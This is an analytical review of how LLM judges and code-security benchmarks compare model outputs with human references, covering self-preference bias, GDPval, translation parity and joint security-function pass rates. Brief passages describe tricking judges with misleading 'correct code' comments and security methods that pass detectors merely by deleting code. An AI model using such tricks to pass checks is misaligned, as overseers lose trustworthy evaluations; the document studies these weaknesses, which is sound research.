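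Crupi and colleagues included human-written code in their study, although the judges saw one function at a time. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests. The researchers treat this as a negative bias, but they calculate bias by subtracting the test result from the verdict, so code that always passes could never have received a positive score. It is fairer to compare only working functions. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 53% of the working functions written by people and 72% of all working functions, so it must have accepted more than 72% of those written by models.

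That gap of at least 19 points is consistent with a preference for machine text, but it could also come from differences in task difficulty. Every problem has a working human solution, but models solve mainly the easier ones, where correct code is probably easier to recognise. Restricting the comparison to problems that both a person and a model had solved would remove most of the difference in difficulty.

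The same study does include human scores for summaries by both models and developers. Raters scored how well the summaries covered the content of Java functions, giving GPT-4 Turbo's an average of 4.68 out of 5 and the original developers' 2.97. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo gave them 4.81 and 3.26. It also scored its own summaries much higher, but the gap of 1.55 points was slightly smaller than the raters' 1.71.

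## Blind expert comparisons where systems overtook human references

The studies of code lack a blind comparison, but such comparisons exist for summaries, translations and office work. In all three fields, there are claims that a system matched or beat the human version, though some have held up better than others.

### Reddit posts and their one-line summaries

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used these summaries as references in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models on people's choices between summaries, then paid labellers to compare the models' summaries with the posters' own. The labellers weren't experts, but they agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

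The labellers preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate the references, was preferred 43% of the time, so fluency alone wasn't enough to beat them. The trained models wrote longer summaries than the posters, and adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points. After that adjustment, the best model still won about 65% of the time.

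In the same paper, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the standard reference, which was the set of highlights that CNN or the Daily Mail published with the story. The highlights probably make poor standalone summaries, so beating them doesn't show that a program that copies three sentences summarises better than journalists do.

Three years later, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human labellers. GPT-4 preferred their model's summaries to the Reddit references about 61% of the time. They had tried two prompts, one asking which summary better covered the important points and another adding that a good summary is concise and omits irrelevant details. To choose between them, they compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. Both judged summaries from three models against summaries from PPO, an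 older training method, at its best setting.

| Win rate against PPO's best summaries | People | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Supervised model | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 17% | 13% | 12% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and DPO appeared to lose. When the prompt requested concision, GPT-4 ranked DPO ahead, as people had. The human figure for DPO comes from 272 judgments, so it could be off by about 6 points. On individual pairs, however, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often with the plain prompt (70%) than with the concise one (67%). It made more errors with the concise prompt, but they cancelled out better in the overall result.

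Rafailov and colleagues then used the concise prompt to compare summaries with the references. But people had checked GPT-4's judgments only on pairs in which models wrote both summaries. A bias toward machine text would have cancelled out in those pairs but raised the 61% by its full effect, and nobody checked that figure directly.

### The translation parity dispute

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), a Microsoft team, reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference in human ratings. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences from 0 to 100. The best system averaged about 69, level with translations the team had commissioned from professionals, while the references supplied with the test set averaged about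 62.

One system matched one set of human translations and clearly beat another set. If the team had used only the supplied references, it could have claimed that the system beat human translators.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They had professional translators choose between the system's output and a human translation, shown either as single sentences or as whole documents.

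| | Chose the machine | Tie | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Even the professionals had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged the accuracy of single sentences. A preference emerged only when they judged whole documents, because some errors are invisible in a single sentence. For example, if a system translates the same name in two ways, each sentence can look fine by itself. Asking about fluency separately also mattered, since the human translations scored higher on fluency even without context.

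*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reports two further problems. About half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier to translate back. The human translators had a bigger lead on text originally written in Chinese. Non-experts distinguished less sharply between human and machine output than professional translators did.

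The announcement was premature, but translation systems did eventually catch up, as the 2024 WMT rankings showed.

These results suggest that a judge with little expertise or context can miss the errors that separate two outputs and rate them about equal, so a system that is still worse than the human reference appears to match it. Similarly, a judge that reads a short program without the surrounding project can't detect that the candidate duplicates an existing function or handles errors differently from the rest of the codebase. But missing such problems favours neither side, so it can't by itself explain a lead like INDICT's.

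### GDPval: a day's work, judged by colleagues

The most careful comparison of this kind is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, engineering and software development. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a *deliverable*, the finished piece of work. Practitioners with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, based the tasks on their real work and produced the deliverables. Every task passed at least three human reviews. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

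For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and the experts preferred the human deliverable in the other 52.4%. The sampling error is 2 to 7 points either way, depending on how often the nine verdicts on a task agreed. The paper also says that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which seems to be a mistaken description of the share that the humans won.

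Counting ties in the model's favour also puts parity above 50%. If two equally good workers tied on 10% of tasks, each would win 45% and have a "wins or ties" score of 55%. Opus 4.1 was therefore further behind the experts than its 47.6% score would mean if parity were 50%.

The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Some experts may therefore have guessed which deliverable came from a machine, which could have biased them in either direction.

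Presentation also affected the verdicts. GPT-5 often lost because of formatting faults, such as black squares in its PDFs. When the team told it to render its files as images and check them, its win rate rose by 5 points. Models did worse against the experts on plain text than on other formats. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat layout may sway graders when the content is no better. That is possible, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. Layout is also part of the job in a slide deck, much more than comments are in a two-line function.

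The team also asked another group of experts to rate deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of the ratings, the experts preferred GPT-5's version, and in 29% they called it bad or catastrophic. In most of the others, they called it acceptable but weaker. The 23% doesn't mean that GPT-5's win rate was too low, because this group saw only losses, and some of the wins would presumably have been reversed too if experts had rated them again.

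### An automated grader for the same tasks

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, the GDPval team built an automated grader from GPT-5. They scored a preference for the model's deliverable as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement between two graders with scores $h$ and $a$ is then the average of

$$1 - |h - a|$$

so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

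The small gap of 5 points is hard to interpret because a grader can often agree with experts without assessing quality. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human deliverable, without examining the work, would agree with the experts about GPT-4o roughly 87% of the time, give or take a few points for ties. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, both among experts and between experts and the grader.

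The grader was less reliable on outputs from strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to self-preference. Close contests alone don't explain this well, because the strongest model in the study was Claude, yet the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on models from outside OpenAI. The team still recommends expert grading. They also excluded 12 tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably, including three software tasks that required running code in languages other than Python, while most studies of code judges have no such rule.

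### Where the comparisons stand in late 2026

Model outputs have since clearly overtaken the human deliverables. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Epoch AI, a research group, experts score GDPval's public leaderboard by comparing two unlabelled deliverables. If experts also produced the figure for GPT-5.5, they preferred the human deliverable in only 15.1% of comparisons. GPT-5.5's wins would merely equal its losses if about 70% of all verdicts were ties, so its lead doesn't depend on how ties are counted.

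Other widely quoted results on these tasks come from LLM judges. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and reports Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other.

| | Judges | Fixed point of the scale | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Human experts | Human deliverables | (win rates, not Elo) |
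| GDPval-AA v2, June 2026 | Panel of LLMs | Human performance at 1000 | Claude Fable 5, 1818 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, November 2026 | Panel of three LLMs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1866 |

The June version makes a rough check on the LLM judges possible. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-5.5 at 1531, which is 531 points above human performance. On the usual Elo scale, its expected score against the human deliverables, with ties counted as half, is

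$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-531/400}} = 95.5\%$$

On the same basis, GPT-5.5 gets at most 84.9% in OpenAI's figure. The human work therefore gets at least 15% of the credit there, compared with less than 5% from the LLM panel.

Some of that gap may have causes other than the judges. Artificial Analysis ran the model with its own tools and settings, and an Elo rating combines results against many opponents, so it may be a poor predictor of the result against any one of them. But if the judges prefer machine text, as the results on summaries in *Blind to the Human Touch* suggest, that would also produce a gap in this direction. Artificial Analysis could test for this preference by having experts regrade a sample of the comparisons against human deliverables.

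The November leaderboard can't support a claim about human work because its fixed reference point is another model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 judges each comparison, with the submissions in random order. The top rankings in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* show little sign that models from the judges' families benefit. Claude Opus 5.5 is level, within the margin of error, with models from Meta and Moonshot, which have no judge on the panel. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, though OpenAI does have a judge on the panel.

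Some newer benchmarks ask graders about specific criteria instead of an overall verdict. *MKA* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, reports that its automated grader agreed with human experts on 96.2% of pass-or-fail decisions. The experts agreed with one another on 99.8%, compared with 70.8% for GDPval's overall preferences. So experts can disagree about which of two reports is better and still agree on almost every fact about each.

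People still have to choose the marking criteria, and their choices can differ. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts who wrote marking schemes for the same questions produced 10.7 criteria on average, and the schemes differed in length by 3.6 criteria. The automated grader was also 6.4 percentage points more lenient than people. Leniency that applies equally to every system does little harm to a ranking, but it could make a system that narrowly lost to a human-marked baseline appear to win.

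### When the reference is wrong

Experts wrote and reviewed GDPval's references, but many benchmarks have references that are wrong or out of date. A judge handles a wrong reference differently depending on whether the reference serves as an answer key or as a competing answer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested judges that grade against an answer key. They took questions from four factual datasets and replaced the correct answer in the key with a wrong one, such as a different person's name. They showed 13 judges candidate answers that matched either the original key or the altered one. A judge that followed its instructions would accept whatever matched the key it was given.

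| Accuracy at following the key, science questions | Original key | Key with a random wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the altered key. The problem almost disappeared when the new key agreed with the judge's own knowledge, so the judges could do the task but relied on that knowledge over the key. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on these questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, but helped when the wrong answer was plausible.

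Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't fix this. That fits their comparisons of small and large models, but not the last two rows of the table. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and training for long reasoning removed most of the drop for Qwen. This looks like a smaller problem for current judges than the paper's title suggests.

When the reference answer is wrong, a judge that overrides it scores more accurately than one that follows it and rewards candidates for repeating the error. The danger is that a judge will also override a correct reference that contradicts its outdated knowledge, such as a program that uses a library function introduced after the judge was trained. Only someone who checks the documentation can tell whether the reference or the judge is right.

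When the reference is an opponent, the judge has no instruction to defer to it. A judge unfamiliar with the new function may call the reference broken and pick the candidate. Lee and colleagues didn't test this case, but a judge that overrules an explicit answer key seems unlikely to defer to an unlabelled opponent.

### Showing a judge good references

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested whether good human references make a judge more neutral between models. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images, and every model scored every caption, once with human captions as a guide and once without. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how good each captioner was, the researchers measured, in standard deviations, how much higher a judge rated its own captions than the other judges did.

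| Self-preference | Without human captions | With human captions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

The human reference captions lowered self-preference in some judges and raised it in others. Koyama and colleagues recommend designing references carefully, but the increases could come from how they measure self-preference. They divide by the spread among the judges, so if the references made the other judges agree more closely, the same small favouritism would produce a larger score. An outlier widens the spread and lowers the score. Leaving out one judge that rated Qwen's captions very harshly nearly doubled Qwen's score with references, from 0.49 to 0.93.

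Combining several judges worked more reliably. An average of five models, weighted to fit human ratings, had a self-preference score of 0.15 without references and agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone did. However, averaging would not remove a preference shared by all five models.

### A better output or a weak reference

A system can beat a reference because its output is good or because the reference is bad, and the win rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Several of the cases above include a way to tell which explanation applies.

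The easiest way to check the strength of the references is to compare a much weaker system with them. Copying three sentences beat the news highlights, so a win over those highlights proves little. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons on GDPval, so GPT-5.5's score reflects a real improvement against references that used to beat a capable model. INDICT's references do worse on this check, since GPT-3.5 rated Llama3-70b's unrevised code as equal to them.

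A more expensive check is to commission new human work, as the Microsoft team did. Suppose programmers write fresh solutions to the CVS tasks, and the judge prefers these to the references 60% of the time. If all three kinds of solution lie on a single scale of quality, their log-odds can be subtracted:

$$\log\frac{0.658}{0.342} - \log\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.25$$

INDICT's best system has a published win rate of 65.8% against the references. With that rate, it would beat the new solutions 56% of the time if they beat the references 60% of the time, but only 45% of the time if they beat the references 70% of the time. Any bias the judge has towards machine text would also affect these estimates, so people should make at least some of the comparisons.

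References in one benchmark can also vary a lot, and some fail their own tests, as Crupi and colleagues found. Imagine a benchmark in which a fifth of the references are broken, and a candidate that beats 95% of those and 58% of the sound ones. Its overall win rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.58 = 65.4\%$$

Both parts are real wins, and a user who would otherwise have copied a broken reference is better off. But only the 58% helps show whether the system writes more helpful code than a competent programmer. Researchers can report it separately once they know which references work.

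## Security and function measured by running the code

Running a program shows whether it gives the right output and whether a particular attack succeeds, while a judge or a rule-based detector can only predict what the program will do. When researchers ran code from several systems designed to write secure programs, many of the published gains shrank or disappeared.

### How two good scores can hide bad code

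Suppose a system writes 100 programs, of which 80 are secure and 70 work. If the 20 insecure programs are all among the 30 that don't work, then 70 programs are both secure and working. If the 20 insecure programs all work, only 50 are both. In general, if a share $s$ of programs is secure and a share $f$ works, the share $j$ that does both is somewhere in the range

$$\max(0,\; s+f-1) \;\leq\; j \;\leq\; \min(s, f)$$

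The two scores can therefore both rise while $j$ falls. A system might start with 60 secure programs, which are also the only ones that work, and end up with 80 secure and 70 working but only 50 that are both. An average of the two scores, such as INDICT's S+H, would also rise.

The *joint pass rate* measures $j$ directly, as the share of outputs that pass both functional and security tests.

Many studies can't even put a lower limit on $j$, because they test security on one set of tasks and function on another. A model could return an empty function whenever a task involved passwords or files, score 100% on the security tasks, and still do well on ordinary programming problems. *CoGate* (2026) criticizes work on secure code generation for still evaluating the two properties separately.

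*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) made early use of the joint rate to evaluate SVEN, a method for making a model's code more secure. SVEN's designers had tried it on an open model called CodeGen. On one task about cross-site scripting (an attack that plants code in a web page), SVEN raised the security score from 22.8% to 100%, but the joint pass rate fell from 18% to 4%.

Papers often give the rate for one attempt and for several. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them pass both kinds of test, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen attempts passes both is

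$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that succeeds on 10 of 100 attempts scores 10% when allowed one attempt and 99.9% when allowed fifty. The figures below are for one attempt, which is closer to what a user gets.

### Judging security without running the code

Most published security scores come from detectors, which are good at spotting dangerous commands. But *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Detectors can also give wrong results when code is slightly rewritten. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for unsafe web address checks in CodeQL, GitHub's detector. The rule catches two insecure functions, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one.

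Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked a sample of Python programs by hand and compared the results with those of three detectors and two language models. Their published counts cover 21 vulnerable and 21 secure programs, all from a model with SVEN applied.

| | Flagged, of 21 vulnerable programs | Flagged, of 21 secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
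| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

All five were right on 50% to 57% of the programs, about as often as a coin toss. The detectors missed most of the vulnerabilities, while Llama labeled every program vulnerable.

Detectors do much better when their rules fit the tasks. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs and found 19 of the 21 vulnerable ones. It searched for specific weaknesses, using queries that people had already inspected. The sample had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs, which overstates CodeQL's ability to find vulnerabilities if most programs in the full study were unflagged.

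A detector's errors can reverse a comparison between people and machines. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compares C++ programs by people with programs by three open models. Clang-tidy, which checks code without running it, made the models' programs look safer, flagging 28% to 34% of them and 59% of the human programs. But when the researchers ran the code with sanitizers, which detect faults such as memory errors during execution, the models' programs triggered them 3.6 times as often as the human ones.

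Language models make different errors from detectors, and the size of those errors depends on the question. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model, VC-Judge, to decide whether a program contains a named type of vulnerability. They compared it with human experts, two GPT-4 models and the Meta detector that INDICT's team used. Each cell below gives the assessor's agreement with the experts, then how many points its overall security score was above or below theirs.

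| | Original tasks | Harder tasks | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's detector | 59%, +40 | 73%, +26 | 58%, +38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76%, −13 | 72%, 0 | 72%, −8 |
| GPT-4o | 75%, −13 | 71%, −8 | 70%, +2 |
| VC-Judge | 78%, +1 | 74%, +6 | 78%, −4 |

The detector made code look far more secure than the experts judged it. The language models' overall scores were closer to the experts', but partly because their mistakes cancelled out. GPT-4 Turbo matched the experts' security score exactly on the harder tasks while disagreeing with them on more than a quarter of the programs. That disagreement would be a problem for a joint pass rate, which depends on a correct verdict for each program.

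VC-Judge's lead is uncertain because the model may have been tested on programs it was trained on. Its training data included 216 labelled programs from the same benchmark, and the published percentages for the original tasks also fit a sample of 216. Naming the weakness probably made the task easier for all the models, and may help explain why they did better than Qwen and Llama in Dai and colleagues' check. Further training may also help. *GoodVibe* (2026) reports that training a judge on labelled code reduced its false alarms without making it miss more vulnerabilities.

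No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether judges reward refusals or code that merely looks safe. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) warns that subtle edits can trick a judge into accepting flawed or malicious code, and says research on such attacks is still at an early stage. Moon and colleagues found that a "correct code" comment made judges more lenient, so a comment about sanitised input might make them more lenient about security. A researcher could easily check this by taking programs that fail a security test, adding that comment or a check that does nothing, and having the judge score them again.

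Refusals are harder to interpret, because a judge that scores only security is right to pass an empty function.

### Four security methods retested

Dai and colleagues retested four methods for making generated code more secure. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model on secure and insecure code. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of each token and adds security hints to the prompt. PromSec runs a detector on the code and revises the prompt until the detector finds nothing.

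The study used 2,341 Python tasks from two benchmarks and applied the methods to five open models, leaving out PromSec on one of them. It also tested PromSec on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each program went through unit tests and three detectors, and counted as secure only if no detector flagged it.

The earlier evaluations had relied mainly on the detector CodeQL, which passed nearly every program, even those from models without any of the four methods. That left almost no room to measure an improvement. On one set of programs by Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder, the security score was 99% with CodeQL, 75% with Bandit and 65% with Bearer.

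On BigCodeBench, the first of the two benchmarks, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered the joint pass rate substantially. CodeGuard+ raised it for two models and lowered it for two others. CodeGuard+ had an advantage because the researchers chose its hints using the flaws that detectors had found in the original model's code.

The results for PromSec show what separate scores would have hidden:

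| BigCodeBench, % of programs | Bandit finds nothing | Bearer finds nothing | Passes all unit tests | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.4 | 64.5 | 50.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with PromSec | 84.7 | 73.3 | 31.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o with PromSec | 74.5 | 68.6 | 46.2 | 35.6 |

With GPT-3.5, PromSec's default model, the security scores from Bandit and Bearer rose by about 9 points, but the joint pass rate fell by nearly 8.

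To find out why, Dai and colleagues looked at 183 cases. In each, DeepSeek-Coder had written a working but insecure program, and one of the methods had produced a program that passed the detectors but failed the tests. In 143 of them, the method had only removed code. One program contained only its imports and the function's opening line. Some of the other outputs were junk, such as the word "task" repeated. INDICT may have done the same to CommandR's C++ programs.

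The methods also damaged code that was already secure and working. On BigCodeBench, between 9% and 84% of these programs stopped working, depending on the method and model. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since any second attempt can fail where the first succeeded.

One objection to the joint pass rate is that it gives no credit for a program that needs only a small fix. Dai and colleagues therefore also used a score called SAFE. An insecure program gets zero, and a secure program that passes a share $p$ of its unit tests gets

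$$\frac{e^{p}-1}{e-1}$$

so passing half the tests earns 0.38. PromSec lowered GPT-3.5's SAFE score from 44.5 to 38.1, a relative drop of 14%, compared with 24% for the joint pass rate. Some of the failures were evidently near misses, but partial credit didn't turn the loss into a gain.

Two weaknesses remain in this retest. Its security verdicts still come from detectors, which missed most of the vulnerabilities in the hand-checked sample. On the second benchmark, GPT-4o passed all the tests on fewer than 9% of tasks. The researchers attributed this to difficulty, but they produced the expected outputs by running the reference solution, so a sensible program that handles an unusual input differently would fail.

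### Tests that carry out the attack

CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, replaces the detector with security tests. Its 119 short tasks are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and cover 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. The task descriptions don't ask for secure code, because many users wouldn't think to.

Functional tests check a program's output. Security tests give the program hostile input and check, for example, whether it hangs, reads memory it shouldn't or lets the input tamper with a database. Two programs with the same behaviour get the same result, however differently they are written.

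Each task has at least two reference implementations. One works but is insecure, so it passes the functional tests and fails at least one security test. This proves that a working solution can contain the flaw and that the tests can catch it. Another passes all the tests, which proves that a secure, working solution exists and that the tests accept it.

CWEval uses reference solutions to check its tests, rather than as answers that outputs must match or beat. INDICT could have used the secure and insecure CVS solutions to check its detector the same way.

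SafeCoder's results show why it matters to test security and function on the same program. Its designers tested them on separate benchmarks and found that SafeCoder made CodeLlama-7B's code much more secure with no loss of function. On CWEval, SafeCoder cut the share of CodeLlama's programs that worked from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. The share of working programs that were secure hardly changed, going from 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code rather than write it securely. Ordinary programming benchmarks wouldn't reveal this, because they rarely involve operations such as opening files or starting processes.

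### The gap in 2026 models

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) uses CWEval to compare 32 models from seven families, with three generations in each. Each model attempted every task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. The paper measures the *functionality-security gap*, the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate. With one attempt per task, this is the share of programs that work but fail a security test.

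The gap for the newest flagship models ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every family had narrowed its gap significantly since its first generation, whether models had one attempt or fifty, but none had closed it.

The gap can make progress look smaller than it is. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working programs 69% of the time and had a gap of 31 points, so about 45% of its working programs were insecure. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working programs 94% of the time and had a gap of 28 points, so about 30% were insecure. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but the joint pass rate rose from 38% to 66%, an improvement a user would notice.

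Newer models also brought back flaws that older ones had avoided. On one text-search task, earlier models wrote code that looked for the exact text. Code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships treats the search text as a regular expression, so an attacker can enter a pattern that ties up the computer. A judge comparing the two versions might well prefer the more flexible search, and only the security test would reveal the vulnerability.

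Some weaknesses barely changed. Nearly every model copied user text into logs without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Other weaknesses depended on the programming language. When a task involved checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% in Python, where the library requires the programmer to specify the algorithm.

The study doesn't include Anthropic's models, and its newest model is from August 2026. Its prompts don't mention security, so it measures what models do by default rather than the best they can do.

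### Security tests as feedback

If tests can find insecure code, a model might use them to fix it. Liang, Gan and colleagues tested this in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (August 2026), a controlled study of four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks. They split each task's tests into a visible set that the model could learn from and a hidden set for scoring. The hidden set used different kinds of behaviour and attack, so a model couldn't pass just by memorising the visible examples.

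Showing models all the visible tests before they wrote any code raised their joint pass rate on hidden tests by an average of 19.3 points across nine combinations of model and benchmark. The rate rose from 22.2% to 73.3% for one Qwen model but fell in two combinations, including from 89.1% to 81.8% for DeepSeek on one benchmark.

The researchers then tested feedback on its own. They took programs the models had written without seeing any tests, ran the visible tests, and sent back a summary of any failures. The model could revise its program twice. Both sides of the comparison began with the same program, so luck in the first draft couldn't explain the difference.

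Of 465 starting programs, feedback led 80 that had not passed both the security and function tests to pass both. No program that had passed both later failed either, though eight of the others stopped working. Sending the full error logs instead of a summary repaired 83 programs and broke 3. In a direct comparison, each kind of feedback did better in six cases and the rest were ties.

Feedback can help only when a visible test fails. In one condition, all 55 of DeepSeek's programs passed every visible test, so the model received no feedback, but about ten programs failed a hidden test. Across the main methods, 6% to 19% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one.

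The study has 2,705 runs but only 31 tasks, and none of its comparisons between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The 80 repairs did happen, but how often feedback would work on other tasks is much less certain.

### Systems that improve both

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) presents SecGent, a system that improved both security and function on CWEval, so the retests don't mean that one has to come at the expense of the other. Before writing any code, SecGent looks up weaknesses in the CWE catalogue that might apply to the task, then writes a functional test and a security test. A separate model call, which isn't given the tests, writes the program. If the program fails, SecGent tries to repair it, and keeps a repair only if the program then passes a test it had failed and still passes any it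 had already passed. The final score comes from CWEval's own tests, which aren't used in the repairs.

The table averages results for four open models. CodeGuarder and RAG add security information to the prompt. In the AutoGen setup, a language model reviews the code and sends it back for changes.

| % of programs | Work | Secure | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.0 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
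| CodeGuarder | 60.1 | 59.6 | 51.9 |
| RAG | 69.5 | 70.4 | 61.9 |
| AutoGen | 79.1 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| SecGent | 79.6 | 76.9 | 71.6 |

CodeGuarder raised the security score by 5 points but barely raised the joint pass rate, because fewer programs worked. SecGent improved all three measures. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, SecGent raised the share of working programs from 84.7% to 92.8% and the joint pass rate from 81.2% to 92.1%. Even with a plain prompt, only 3.5% of Sonnet's programs worked but failed a security test, so the wide gaps in the longitudinal study aren't inevitable.

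Most of SecGent's gain on Sonnet came before any repair. Its first drafts had a joint pass rate of 89.4%, which suggests that the information about weaknesses improved the code more than the test feedback did. CWEval's tasks draw on documentation of CWE weaknesses, so looking up the same catalogue may help more here than it would on ordinary software.

Some of the failures show how security advice can make a program less helpful. One task was to write a function that stores web headers. The RAG version blocked the attack and passed the security test, but it failed the functional test because it accepted only a single language code and so rejected an ordinary browser setting that listed two languages.

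SecGent's own tests were also sometimes wrong. One required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, which the command doesn't print. The original program was correct, but SecGent's repair added a made-up line to the listing.

### After the tests pass

A program can pass a security test and still be insecure, since an attacker may try something that the test's author didn't. For flaws that can't easily be tested by running the code, *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) uses a majority vote among several LLM judges. This covers more kinds of weakness, but again allows for errors by the judges. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) notes that many vulnerabilities can escape even a combination of detection tools.

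Tests can also be too strict. If the user never said what the averaging function should do with an empty list, a test of that case enforces its author's preference, and a program that makes the other reasonable choice fails.

Ordinary tests also don't measure whether code is readable, whether its comments help or whether it fits the rest of a project. These properties matter most once two programs both pass. CWEval's secure references pass every test by design, so a candidate can match them on the joint pass rate but never beat them. Showing that a candidate is more helpful than such a reference still requires people to compare the two, or a judge validated on pairs in which both programs work.
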